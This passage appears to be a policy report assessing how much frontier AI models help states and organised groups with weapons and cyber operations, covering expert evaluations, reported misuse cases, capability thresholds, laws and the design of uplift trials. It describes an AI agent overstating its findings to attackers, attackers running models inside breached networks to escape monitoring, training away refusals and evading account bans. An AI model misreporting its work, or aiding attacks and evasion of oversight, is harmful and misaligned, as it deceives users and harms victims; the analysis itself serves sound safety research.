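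Anthropic later had a model search everything the contractors had written. Of the 1,197 conversations it flagged as high risk, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clear misuse. Most of the conversations were short, which makes it less likely that anyone got help with a long project. But a search for obviously harmful content could miss a patient attacker whose questions each looked harmless. Anthropic said discovering this gap made it think other similar problems were more likely.

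In a separate incident, a few contractors used models they were not supposed to have, including Mythos Preview, which was available to them without the biological filters for about two weeks. Nobody took the model's weights. These lapses weaken one argument for dismissing the expert results, that only trusted testers could ever use an unrestricted model. They don't show that any state used its models for weapons work.

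### A judgement that rests on a few people

Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.1 depend heavily on a few experts. Three chemists rated the uplift it gave. Two rated it 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0. The average of 2 matches none of their ratings, and the median of 3 doesn't reflect the third chemist's view. That chemist may have asked about a harder problem, used the model less skilfully or had a stricter idea of what counts as help. With 30 chemists, Anthropic could have begun to tell these explanations apart.

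Testing with more experts would take more time, which is already short. Anthropic published the results for Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after those for Mythos 5, while Active Site needed more than a year for its trial of novices. Human tests will probably stay small unless developers delay releases or keep a panel of experts ready.

Automated tests are faster, but they can hold a model back. In the RNA test, each model could use a million tokens, which cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's price. People were allowed two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 if a specialist earns $150 to $250 an hour. A state would have no reason to stop at $50, so a fairer test would show how the score changes as the budget grows. But this objection does little to weaken the overall conclusion. Mythos 5.1 already matched leading human candidates on the test, and Anthropic placed it below the threshold because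 of its weak ideas and judgement, which the RNA task would not have measured even with a larger budget.

The lack of independent assessment is harder to defend. METR tested the model's ability to do AI research and reached a conclusion consistent with Anthropic's. For biology and chemistry, outside experts took part in the tests and graded plans, but Anthropic does not report that any outside body examined all the evidence and reached its own view on whether the model met the threshold. The public evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic chose which evidence to publish and has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

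Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can order an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to The Next Web, it had not ordered one for the August report. A reviewer with access to the full scores and conversations could check whether the experts disagreed more than the published summaries suggest, and whether the plans failed because of the model or because of the people using it. To measure how much the model helped the crop-disease teams, researchers would need new teams who worked without it.

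## What have states and organised groups achieved in practice?

States and criminal groups already use language models in real operations, where no researcher limits their time, staff or tools. Their results are only a rough check on predictions from tests, because nobody knows how the same groups would have done without the models.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

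The group had built its own scaffold, which ran several copies of Claude at once, connected them to hacking tools, and kept records so that work could resume after a break. Most of the tools were free and public, and the group's engineers mainly worked on connecting them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

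Claude also made mistakes that the group had to catch. It often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Such mistakes matter less in hacking than they would in biology, because a false password fails as soon as somebody tries it.

Several outside experts doubted how independently the AI had worked. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa found the 90% figure hard to believe and thought ordinary scripts could have saved similar effort. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but thought it was new for an AI to coordinate so much of them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open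 models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let other investigators check its account.

Even if AI did 80% to 90% of the work, that share doesn't measure uplift. If people would otherwise have done all the work by hand, and now did 10% to 20% of it, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. But hackers automated a lot of this work long before language models existed, so the saving was probably smaller. And if the group would have broken into the same few organisations anyway, its success rate didn't rise.

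### A year of wider use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved models of the Fable or Mythos class, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which somebody trains a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. The other cases therefore give little idea of what a state could do with Anthropic's best models.

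| Who | What they attempted | What Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Spying on more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine | Email stolen from at least eight organisations |
| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan, including two undergraduates | Break-ins at about 50 organisations | Several successful break-ins; more than a dozen possible new software flaws found in a month |
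| One French-speaking activist | Break-ins at 42 organisations linked to European politics | Access to at least 14 |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Three guided-weapon programmes | One test firing, which apparently failed |

Anthropic concludes that AI has "leveled the playing field" between states and criminals, who now differ mainly in what they want. If so, criminals have gained more than states, relative to where they started. The 2025 group's scaffold doesn't seem to have kept it ahead for long. By September 2026, free toolkits reproduced much of it, and Anthropic found actors of every kind working in a similar way.

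The conclusion is better supported for the activist than for the states. One person ran a campaign that would once have needed a team, and got into a third of the targets. The Chinese state group got into only a handful of its 30 targets, but large technology companies and government agencies are presumably harder to break into than political parties and small media outlets. Anthropic may also have seen most of what the activist did but only a fraction of what the states did. A state's best hackers may never have used Claude, so a comparison based on Claude accounts could make states look weaker than they are.

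The cyber operations relied on familiar kinds of attack, carried out faster and against more victims. Experts who tested Mythos similarly found that it saved time but produced few new ideas. Fast routine work can still produce something new when a computer can check each result. The Hunan group had agents searching security products for flaws around the clock, and confirmed several previously unknown ones in its own laboratory.

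The Yemeni engineers used Claude in place of human programmers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing. Hours after the failed firing, they asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic doesn't know whether the software or the hardware caused the failure, and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. A trial that graded only the code might have recorded a large benefit.

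A user whom Anthropic links to Chinese military research had more of the advantages of an established organisation. This user built about 16 modules of software for planning attacks on air defences, went through 12 versions, and connected the result to a model running on an internal network. Another user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and had Claude act as a hostile reviewer after each draft. Both users fitted a model into a longer process, which a trial lasting an afternoon can't include. Neither case shows how well the finished product would work.

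The five biology cases are harder to interpret. At least four involved state-supported research or a state-linked laboratory. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's safeguards confined that work to two weak models, which the company judged had mostly given clerical help. In another, somebody used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. State-linked laboratories want these models, but the cases don't show that the models have brought any of them closer to a weapon.

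### What Google and OpenAI found

Google can observe attackers both by running the Gemini models and through its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that in early 2025, groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran used Gemini to fix code and research weaknesses, but mostly failed to gain any new offensive ability. In October 2025, OpenAI similarly reported that the malicious users it had banned were adding AI to old methods to work faster.

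Google's view then changed quickly. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in late 2025. In May, Google wrote of "industrial-scale" use. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September, one China-linked group was combining several models to build an automated attack system. Influence campaigns had changed less. Russian and Iranian groups used AI to monitor Telegram channels and create false personas, but Google saw no major leap in what such campaigns achieved.

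In November, Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI ran entirely without human involvement. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the system watched for security updates, worked out which flaw each one fixed, and attacked computers running the software. The 2025 campaign needed people to approve its main steps, so attackers removed that limit within about 14 months. But Google named no state or group, so the attack can't be credited to either a government or an amateur.

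The automated tools also left investigators plenty of evidence. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, had argued that AI's speed and scale would mostly help attackers who care more about hacking as many targets as possible than about staying hidden, and that Western governments would probably keep to slower methods. If he is right, two states with equal budgets could gain very different amounts from the same model, depending on how much each minds getting caught.

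### The operations nobody sees

Companies can report only the misuse they detect. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose states run 100 operations with AI, 40 of them through commercial services that monitor their users. If the companies detect half of those 40 and report a quarter of those they detect, the public learns about five. The most careful users are the most likely to be missing, so the five are not a random sample.

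States have already begun to avoid monitored services. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google found a China-linked group running a model inside cloud systems the group had broken into, during a campaign against American medical facilities. Ticong (2026) notes in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* that this gives the attackers free computing power and reduces outside monitoring. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations, Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*. Lee (2026) argues more broadly in the opinion article *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

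The lack of public cases of AI-assisted weapons programmes is much weaker evidence that none exist than a lack of public cases of AI-assisted hacking would be. The victim of a cyberattack may notice it and call in investigators, whereas a weapons laboratory running a model on its own computers has no victim until somebody uses the weapon.

The selection of published cases can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic states that it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Groups that tried a model, found it useless and gave up are unlikely to appear in published reports. AI companies and security firms also have commercial reasons to publicise impressive attacks, especially ones they stopped. Nobody can tell from the published cases how the average state programme is doing.

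### Do resources turn into capability?

The history of biological weapons gives good reason to doubt that money and staff are enough for a weapons programme to succeed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley used archives and interviews with former weapons scientists to argue that bioweapons programmes rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent. In her view, success depended on how well an organisation created and passed on knowledge, which secrecy made harder.

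The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme, with tens of thousands of employees. Many worked for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the 1970s. Anthropic notes that most of Biopreparat's researchers were not told its real purpose and thought they were doing basic or defensive work. That protected the secret, but people who don't know what a project is for can't easily tell when it is going wrong. The programme also kept its institutes apart, and central planning rewarded managers for reporting that they had met targets. When a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took over production of an anthrax weapon developed at another site, it needed experienced staff as well as written instructions, and the work took several years.

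The Soviet programme produced weapons, but it achieved less than its size suggests, particularly in its attempts to create new agents.

Iraq ended its first biological weapons effort in the late 1970s, having achieved little, and started another in the 1980s. By the Gulf War of 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads, though international inspectors later judged them crude. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames much of these shortcomings on authoritarian management. A small group of scientists was under pressure to show results quickly, so they had good reason to increase production instead of solving problems that might take years.

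The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and members with scientific degrees. It tried several times to spread biological agents in the early 1990s, but is not known to have killed anyone that way. It had more success with chemical weapons, killing more than a dozen people in a nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and found that the cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund these programmes but distorted how members developed and judged them. The leader's inner circle valued loyalty and secrecy, so few qualified people were in a position to point out mistakes.

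A model could have helped with some of this. It could have answered Iraqi scientists' questions when they had no foreign consultant to ask, or searched Soviet records for an earlier solution to the problem at Stepnogorsk. It might also have given Aum's members some of the technical criticism they couldn't get from one another.

An AI model could not have forced anyone to take its advice, since a leader who ignored his chemists could ignore a chatbot too. A model like Mythos 5 may also give him few warnings, because it sometimes carried out requests after identifying flaws in them. A model given the reports of Soviet institutes might have repeated their exaggerated results more persuasively. Somebody would also still have had to obtain the missing equipment and do the experiments.

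But AI might make it easier to run a programme in secret, a benefit that no published trial has measured. A team of 50 has 1,225 pairs of people who may need to share information, while a team of ten has only 45. If a model let ten people do the work of 50, a government could tell all ten the whole plan and still have fewer people who might defect or talk. Two senior scientists from the Soviet programme defected around the end of the Cold War and revealed much of it. The reduction in staff would be largest in planning, analysis and software, because laboratory work also needs people to carry out physical tasks.

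These cases also weaken the assumption that a state would automatically get the best out of a model. It could afford the scientists, AI engineers and laboratories and still organise them badly. But history can't show how often that would happen now, because most of the well-documented programmes ended more than 30 years ago. Historians also know most about the programmes that collapsed, lost a war or had defectors, so they may be missing well-run ones that are still secret.

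### Was hands-on knowledge the barrier?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others who study these programmes emphasise tacit knowledge. Living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them, so two teams can follow the same instructions and get different results. If a lack of tacit knowledge was the main barrier, a model that only gives written advice should help an untrained person much less than its test scores suggest.

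Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published in December 2025. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. They also asked three models from 2024 about a virology laboratory task that could apply to dangerous viruses, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

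Brent and McKelvey's evidence shows that much more can be put into words than some experts assumed, but not that a novice could carry out the instructions. They tested what the models wrote, not what anybody did with it. The explosive also involved chemistry, which doesn't have the same difficulties as keeping living material alive. Two months later, Active Site published its trial, in which novices with better models completed all three core tasks no more often than novices without them.

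However, that trial does not prove the historians right, because some of the failures may have been due to the models' wrong advice rather than lack of practice. A trial with a 2026 model would test Brent and McKelvey's argument much better. If novices still failed when the advice was right, that would be strong evidence that practice is important.

The answer also affects who gains. If written knowledge was the main barrier, a good model removes it for anyone, and novices should gain most relative to where they started. If practical skill was the barrier, a model helps an organisation more when its staff already have that skill and can act on the advice. Trials with novices would then miss much of the benefit, unless those staff are so skilled that they hardly need advice (the ceiling objection). The historians' other finding suggests smaller gains for both groups, because a badly run programme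 wastes good advice just as it wastes good scientists' work.

### Can a state get the model it wants?

Anthropic acknowledged in June that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting an unrestricted version of Mythos 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the US intelligence agencies' judgement that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and adds that the raw abilities of frontier models could accelerate these programmes.

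The September cases suggest that ordinary models are easy to access and restricted ones are harder. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that supplied its models to virologists in countries where it offers no service, but the operator was back within days. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. That is mildly reassuring about criminals, but it is little evidence about a state that could recruit an employee or spend years trying to steal the weights.

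Many states may not need to steal a model, because they can run an open-weight one on their own computers. No company can then monitor their conversations or cut off their access, and they can train away the model's refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. If the safeguards turn out to be flawed, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a developer can fix a hosted model for every user at once.

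Open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker, but this matters less for long projects. If the best open model is nine months behind, waiting for it delays a state's ten-year weapons programme by less than 8%, but a spy who wants to use a software flaw before the software's maker fixes it can't wait that long. Open-weight models may also catch up faster through distillation. Anthropic has attributed recent distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, though none of the campaigns it observed targeted Mythos 5. It says its own research shows that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even from exchanges that contain little about either subject. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in these claims as well as a safety one.

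A state can also use a good model for a short time to build something that keeps working after the state loses access. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni engineers, they had made a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. In Mali, a consultant probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but this had no effect on the finished system, which runs on local models in Mali.

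## Whose abilities do company policies and laws tell evaluators to consider?

A developer's safety policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer plans stronger safeguards. If a threshold covers only help to novices, a model could save a state's weapons scientists years of work without reaching it.

The kind of help a model gives matters, as well as who gets it. A model can speed up people who could already do the work, make them more likely to succeed, or replace an expert they would otherwise have had to recruit.

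### What three companies count

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It gives the date of each text because companies revise these policies often. Anthropic, for example, put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

| Policy | Threshold | Who gets the help | What counts |
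|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background | Significant help |
| | Novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Replacing scarce experts |
| | Cyberattacks | No threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant background | Help that enables them to create known threats |
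| | Biological and chemical, "Critical" | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Enabling a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the work without people |
| | Cyber, "High" and "Critical" | Anyone | What the model can automate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
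| | Cyber | Anyone | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |

Speeding up experts' work is not enough by itself to meet any of the biological thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" level comes closest to covering a state laboratory, but the model has to enable an expert to develop the threat, not just save time on a project the expert could finish anyway. Google DeepMind's measure, expected harm, is broader because it increases when attacks become faster, likelier or deadlier. But its biological threshold covers only actors with low to medium resources, which leaves out a major state programme.

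The cyber thresholds don't depend on the user's skill, which makes sense if the model does most of the hacking. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Mowshowitz finds this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to warrant one. Anthropic still restricts the use of its models for hacking. When filters on Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, Anthropic blocks it or passes it to a weaker model.

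OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates keep a series of small gains from going unnoticed.

### How Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold changed

Anthropic has described the people it worries about in three ways since 2025.

| In effect from | Who gets the help | What the model has to do |
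|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | State programmes with moderate resources | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons |
| February 2026 | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significantly help them obtain and use weapons far worse than Covid-19 |
| May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Replace scarce experts in developing weapons comparable to Covid-19 or worse |

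The 2025 text listed substantially speeding up existing work as one example of what would count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that example, but the phrase "significantly help" was broad enough to include it. Under the May version, the test is whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. To meet it, a team using the model would have to be able to complete the whole process, from design to use, without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of a few hundred world leaders in the field.

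The revised threshold is harder to reach because significant help is no longer enough, but easier to reach because the weapon no longer has to be far worse than Covid-19.

A "well-resourced team" in this policy is also much smaller than a major state programme. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent doctoral graduates of top universities. Its budget is roughly OC4 on RAND's scale, one level below the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic says it chose the kind of team a real attacker could plausibly assemble.

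The change probably affected the verdict on Claude Mythos 5. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet uplift actors who were already well resourced. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the February wording for crossing the threshold, but Anthropic used the May wording and placed the model below the threshold. Mythos 5 might also have stayed below the old threshold if its help didn't extend to weapons far worse than Covid-19. Anthropic did not publish a judgement under the old wording.

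Anthropic (2026) gives only one reason for the revision, "to better track the threat model of concern". A reasonable case for it is that almost any good research assistant significantly helps a team of experts, so every strong model might cross a threshold based on help, which would then give the developer no useful information. A model that replaces a rare specialist, by contrast, changes who can attempt the project.

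But the new wording took effect on May 26, two weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5, the model for which it mattered most. Mowshowitz thinks companies should need much better reasons to change a rule when they are about to release a model for which it matters. He accepts replacement as the main scenario but worries about considering only that. He points out that an attacker may be held up by just one or two problems, which a single conversation might solve. If those problems don't require a world-leading specialist, solving them would not count as replacement.

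### Faster, more likely to succeed, and still below the threshold

Suppose a team of competent biologists wants to develop a new agent. Most of the work would take them five years. They have a 2% chance of managing one further step alone and would have a 40% chance with a world-leading specialist. The table compares three imaginary AI models.

| | Time for the rest of the work | Chance at the hardest step | Crosses Anthropic's threshold? |
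|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 5 years | 2% | |
| Model A | 2 years | 2% | No |
| Model B | 2 years | 10% | Probably not |
| Model C | 5 years | 40% | Yes |

Model B saves the team three years and makes success five times as likely, but it's still a poor substitute for the specialist. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 in much the same way.

Now suppose a state already employs the specialist, so it has a 40% chance of succeeding at the hardest step without AI. Model C adds little, while A and B still save three years. The threshold catches only Model C, which is the least useful of the three to this state.

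Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research counts acceleration. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that progress must be faster than in the past. If AI only keeps progress from slowing, the threshold isn't met, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

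In principle, that threshold also covers models that dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams in fields that could upset the balance of power, and Anthropic lists weapons among those fields. For now, its formal evaluations cover only AI research, which it finds easier to assess. Mowshowitz reports that the company's August review also looked at weapons development, but that it was mostly too early to see much acceleration. The policy therefore covers the gain a major state weapons programme might get, but has no worked-out test for it.

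### What crossing the threshold would have changed

Anthropic's February and July policies set out the same safeguards for models above the novel-weapons threshold. The company would apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect them. Fable 5 already had extra biology filters, so users might have noticed little difference if these safeguards had applied to it.

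To protect models above the threshold from theft, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop most OC4 operations. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't, but its risk reports must discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether the company meets the matching standard. Anthropic kept its existing security for Mythos 5, though it thought a determined state might well get past those protections. If it had placed the model above the threshold, it would probably have had to admit that it fell short of its own recommendation.

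### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal duty to test for well-resourced actors. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which may include larger computing budgets, better scaffolds and further training. They also agree to match the elicitation that people misusing the model could realistically carry out in the scenario being tested.

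How much work that means depends on the scenario. A developer that considers a lone graduate only has to match what that person could do, while one that considers a state laboratory needs skilled engineers, a large computing budget and probably specialist data. The code's description of chemical and biological risk includes both making attacks possible for more people and increasing the damage attackers can do, so a developer would struggle to justify ignoring capable actors altogether. But no company can match a government's classified archive, and people could easily disagree about what "realistic" means.

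Anthropic once had a similar rule. In October 2024, it replaced specific requirements, such as spending 1% of computing power on elicitation, with a general requirement to match the effort expected from potential adversaries. At the same time, it disclosed that some of its earlier evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Its July 2026 policy no longer contains the rule, but Anthropic has signed the EU code.

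California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers decide whose abilities to consider and how thoroughly to elicit a model's capabilities. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model.

Its definition of catastrophic risk covers "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if that assistance could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The phrase describes the quality of the help, so it doesn't exclude help to a state's scientists. For cyberattacks, the definition covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight. It might therefore exclude attacks by state hackers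 who closely direct a model, however much the model speeds up their work.

Developers write their own thresholds, so SB 53 gives legal force to whatever wording they choose. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in a separate compliance framework, but it applied the same weapons thresholds under both documents when it assessed Mythos 5. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days.

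New York's legislature originally passed a more demanding bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required developers to consider in their test procedures whether somebody could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. A rich organisation can do all of these things. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators. The amendments replaced most of its text with duties modelled on California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

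### Should thresholds focus on novices?

There are far more novices than states, and the possible harm from lone attackers is enough by itself to justify safeguards. Righetti estimates that his imagined AI coach would add risk equivalent to 12,000 expected deaths a year. A threshold based on novices can also protect against some experts, because the filters it triggers apply to everyone who uses the public product. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic first adopted such safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as a precaution.

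Developers can also do more to stop novices than to stop states. Filters and account bans work reasonably well against people who have no other way to get a strong model. In May 2025, Anthropic said that, for known weapons, it was mainly concerned about large numbers of people reaching a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It therefore did not require its security standard to stop sophisticated insiders. A state can steal a model or run an open-weight one, so a developer that found a model would greatly help states might not be able to prevent them from using it.

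That is a good reason to have a threshold for novices, but not to have only that one. A developer can still protect a model's weights better, give fewer people access or warn governments. To decide how much these measures are worth, the developer needs to know what a state would gain from the model. Spending hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent a theft might be excessive if the stolen model would save a weapons programme two months, but would be easier to justify if it would save three years.

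Anthropic ties its security recommendations to the thresholds. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for a model that has crossed only the known-weapons threshold, and a much higher standard only once a model can replace scarce weapons experts or automate research. A model that saved a state years of work without doing either could therefore have too little protection against theft by a state, which would have the most to gain from stealing it. Anthropic could close this gap by adding acceleration to its novel-weapons threshold, as it has for AI research, but it would have to decide how much acceleration should count as crossing the threshold.

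## How could a test measure what a well-resourced actor would gain?

Before Anthropic could count acceleration towards its novel-weapons threshold, it would need a way to measure how much a model speeds up a capable team. The most direct way is to take two equally good teams with the same records, equipment, time and money, give only one of them the model, and compare their progress. That would measure the model's total contribution. To find out how much of that contribution depended on the users, the software, the data or the computing budget, researchers would have to vary each of these separately.

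### A harmless project

The test project has to resemble weapons work in the ways that affect uplift, without teaching anyone to make a weapon. It should take several steps and end in a result a laboratory can measure. It should also be hard enough that experts often fall short, so that they have room to improve.

Gibson assembly, the DNA-joining reaction that OpenAI and Red Queen Bio used GPT-5 to improve, meets some of these requirements. OpenAI chose it partly because it runs in one tube at one temperature and there is a clear quantity to maximise. But it is only one step. In a fuller project, teams might design a better version of an ordinary industrial enzyme, make it and test it. A biotechnology company could lend its unpublished results on related enzymes as the private archive.

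Even a harmless project could produce hazardous findings. A scaffold that works well for enzymes might also work for something dangerous, and attackers could learn from a detailed report which improvements are worth paying for. Researchers could publish the size of each gain and share the scaffold only with vetted evaluators, but this would make the result harder for other scientists to check.

### Varying four things separately

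Researchers could use a factorial design, which tests every combination of the chosen factors. They might compare two versions of each of four factors: expertise (novices or experts), interface (a chat window or a custom scaffold), data (public papers or a private archive) and token budget (small or large). This would require 16 groups with the model. It would require only four groups without the model, one for each combination of expertise and data, because those groups have no scaffold or tokens.

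| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Experts with the model and experts without it | Uplift for experts |
| Experts' uplift and novices' uplift | Whether expertise increases or reduces the benefit |
| Custom scaffold and chat window, with the same model, users, data and tokens | The effect of the scaffold |
| Uplift with the archive and uplift without it | How private data change the benefit of AI |
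| Large and small token budget, with everything else the same | The effect of more computing |

The groups without the model should get the same total budget and be free to spend it on consultants or ordinary software, because a state without a good model would spend the money on alternatives.

Testing each factor separately would miss any interaction between the factors. The invented figures below are success rates for experts who all have the same model.

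| | Public papers | Private archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | 20% | 25% |
| Custom scaffold | 30% | 60% |

The archive alone adds five percentage points and the scaffold alone adds ten, so a researcher who tested them separately might expect a rate of 35% with both. The actual rate is 60%, because the scaffold can search the whole archive and a person pasting files into a chat window can't. Resources can also add less together than the sum of their separate effects. A scaffold that mostly catches mistakes experts would have noticed anyway will help experts less than novices.

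Researchers who can run only two groups should probably give both experts and the archive, and give only one the model, the scaffold and a large token budget. They would measure the combined gain, which matters most for judging the risk from a state, but would not learn which of the three additions mattered.

### How many people would it take?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 6.6% of the novices without AI completed all three core tasks. Suppose a new trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a model that doubles this rate to 13.2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the model makes no difference. A standard formula gives the number of people in each group:

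n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ at 0.066 and p₂ at 0.132, n is about 318 people in each group, so the trial needs about 636 people, four times as many as Active Site had.

Experts would start from a higher success rate, which can make the trial much smaller or slightly larger.

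| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 318 |
| 30% | 60% | 40 |
| 60% | 70% | 354 |

A large gain would be easy to detect among experts who usually fail at a task. But if most experts already succeed, detecting a gain of ten percentage points takes more participants than detecting a doubling of the success rate among novices.

If each of the 20 groups in the full design had 318 people, the trial would need 6,360. The factorial design needs far fewer, because each person takes part in several comparisons. With 40 people in each of the 16 groups that have the model, 320 would have the custom scaffold and 320 would have the chat window, enough to detect a doubling from 6.6% on average. Detecting an interaction of 6.6 points would take about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, or roughly 2,560.

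Researchers can't recruit experts in these numbers. If 636 specialists each worked the same 156 hours as Active Site's novices and earned $150 to $250 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $15 million to $25 million. A government could afford that, but a narrow field may have only a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. Testing teams would take even more people, because teammates share their results and each team therefore counts as a single observation. A test with 636 teams of three would need 1,908 experts. Even in fields with far more people, researchers settle for substitutes. One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues wanted to test lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time cost too much.

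### Learning more from a few experts

Each expert could do two similar projects, one with the model and one without it, in random order. Comparing each expert's two results removes much of the variation between experts. If r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two projects, this design needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups to reach the same precision. With r at 0.6, 20 experts could give the same precision as 100 split into separate groups.

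Comparing an expert's work on two projects, one with the model and one without, assumes that the first project doesn't affect the second. An expert who learns a useful method from the model will probably remember it in a later project without the model, which would make the uplift look smaller. Randomising whether experts use the model first or second spreads this problem evenly but doesn't remove it. The design also doesn't suit a workplace that has reorganised around AI, because nobody can undo a reorganisation between two projects.

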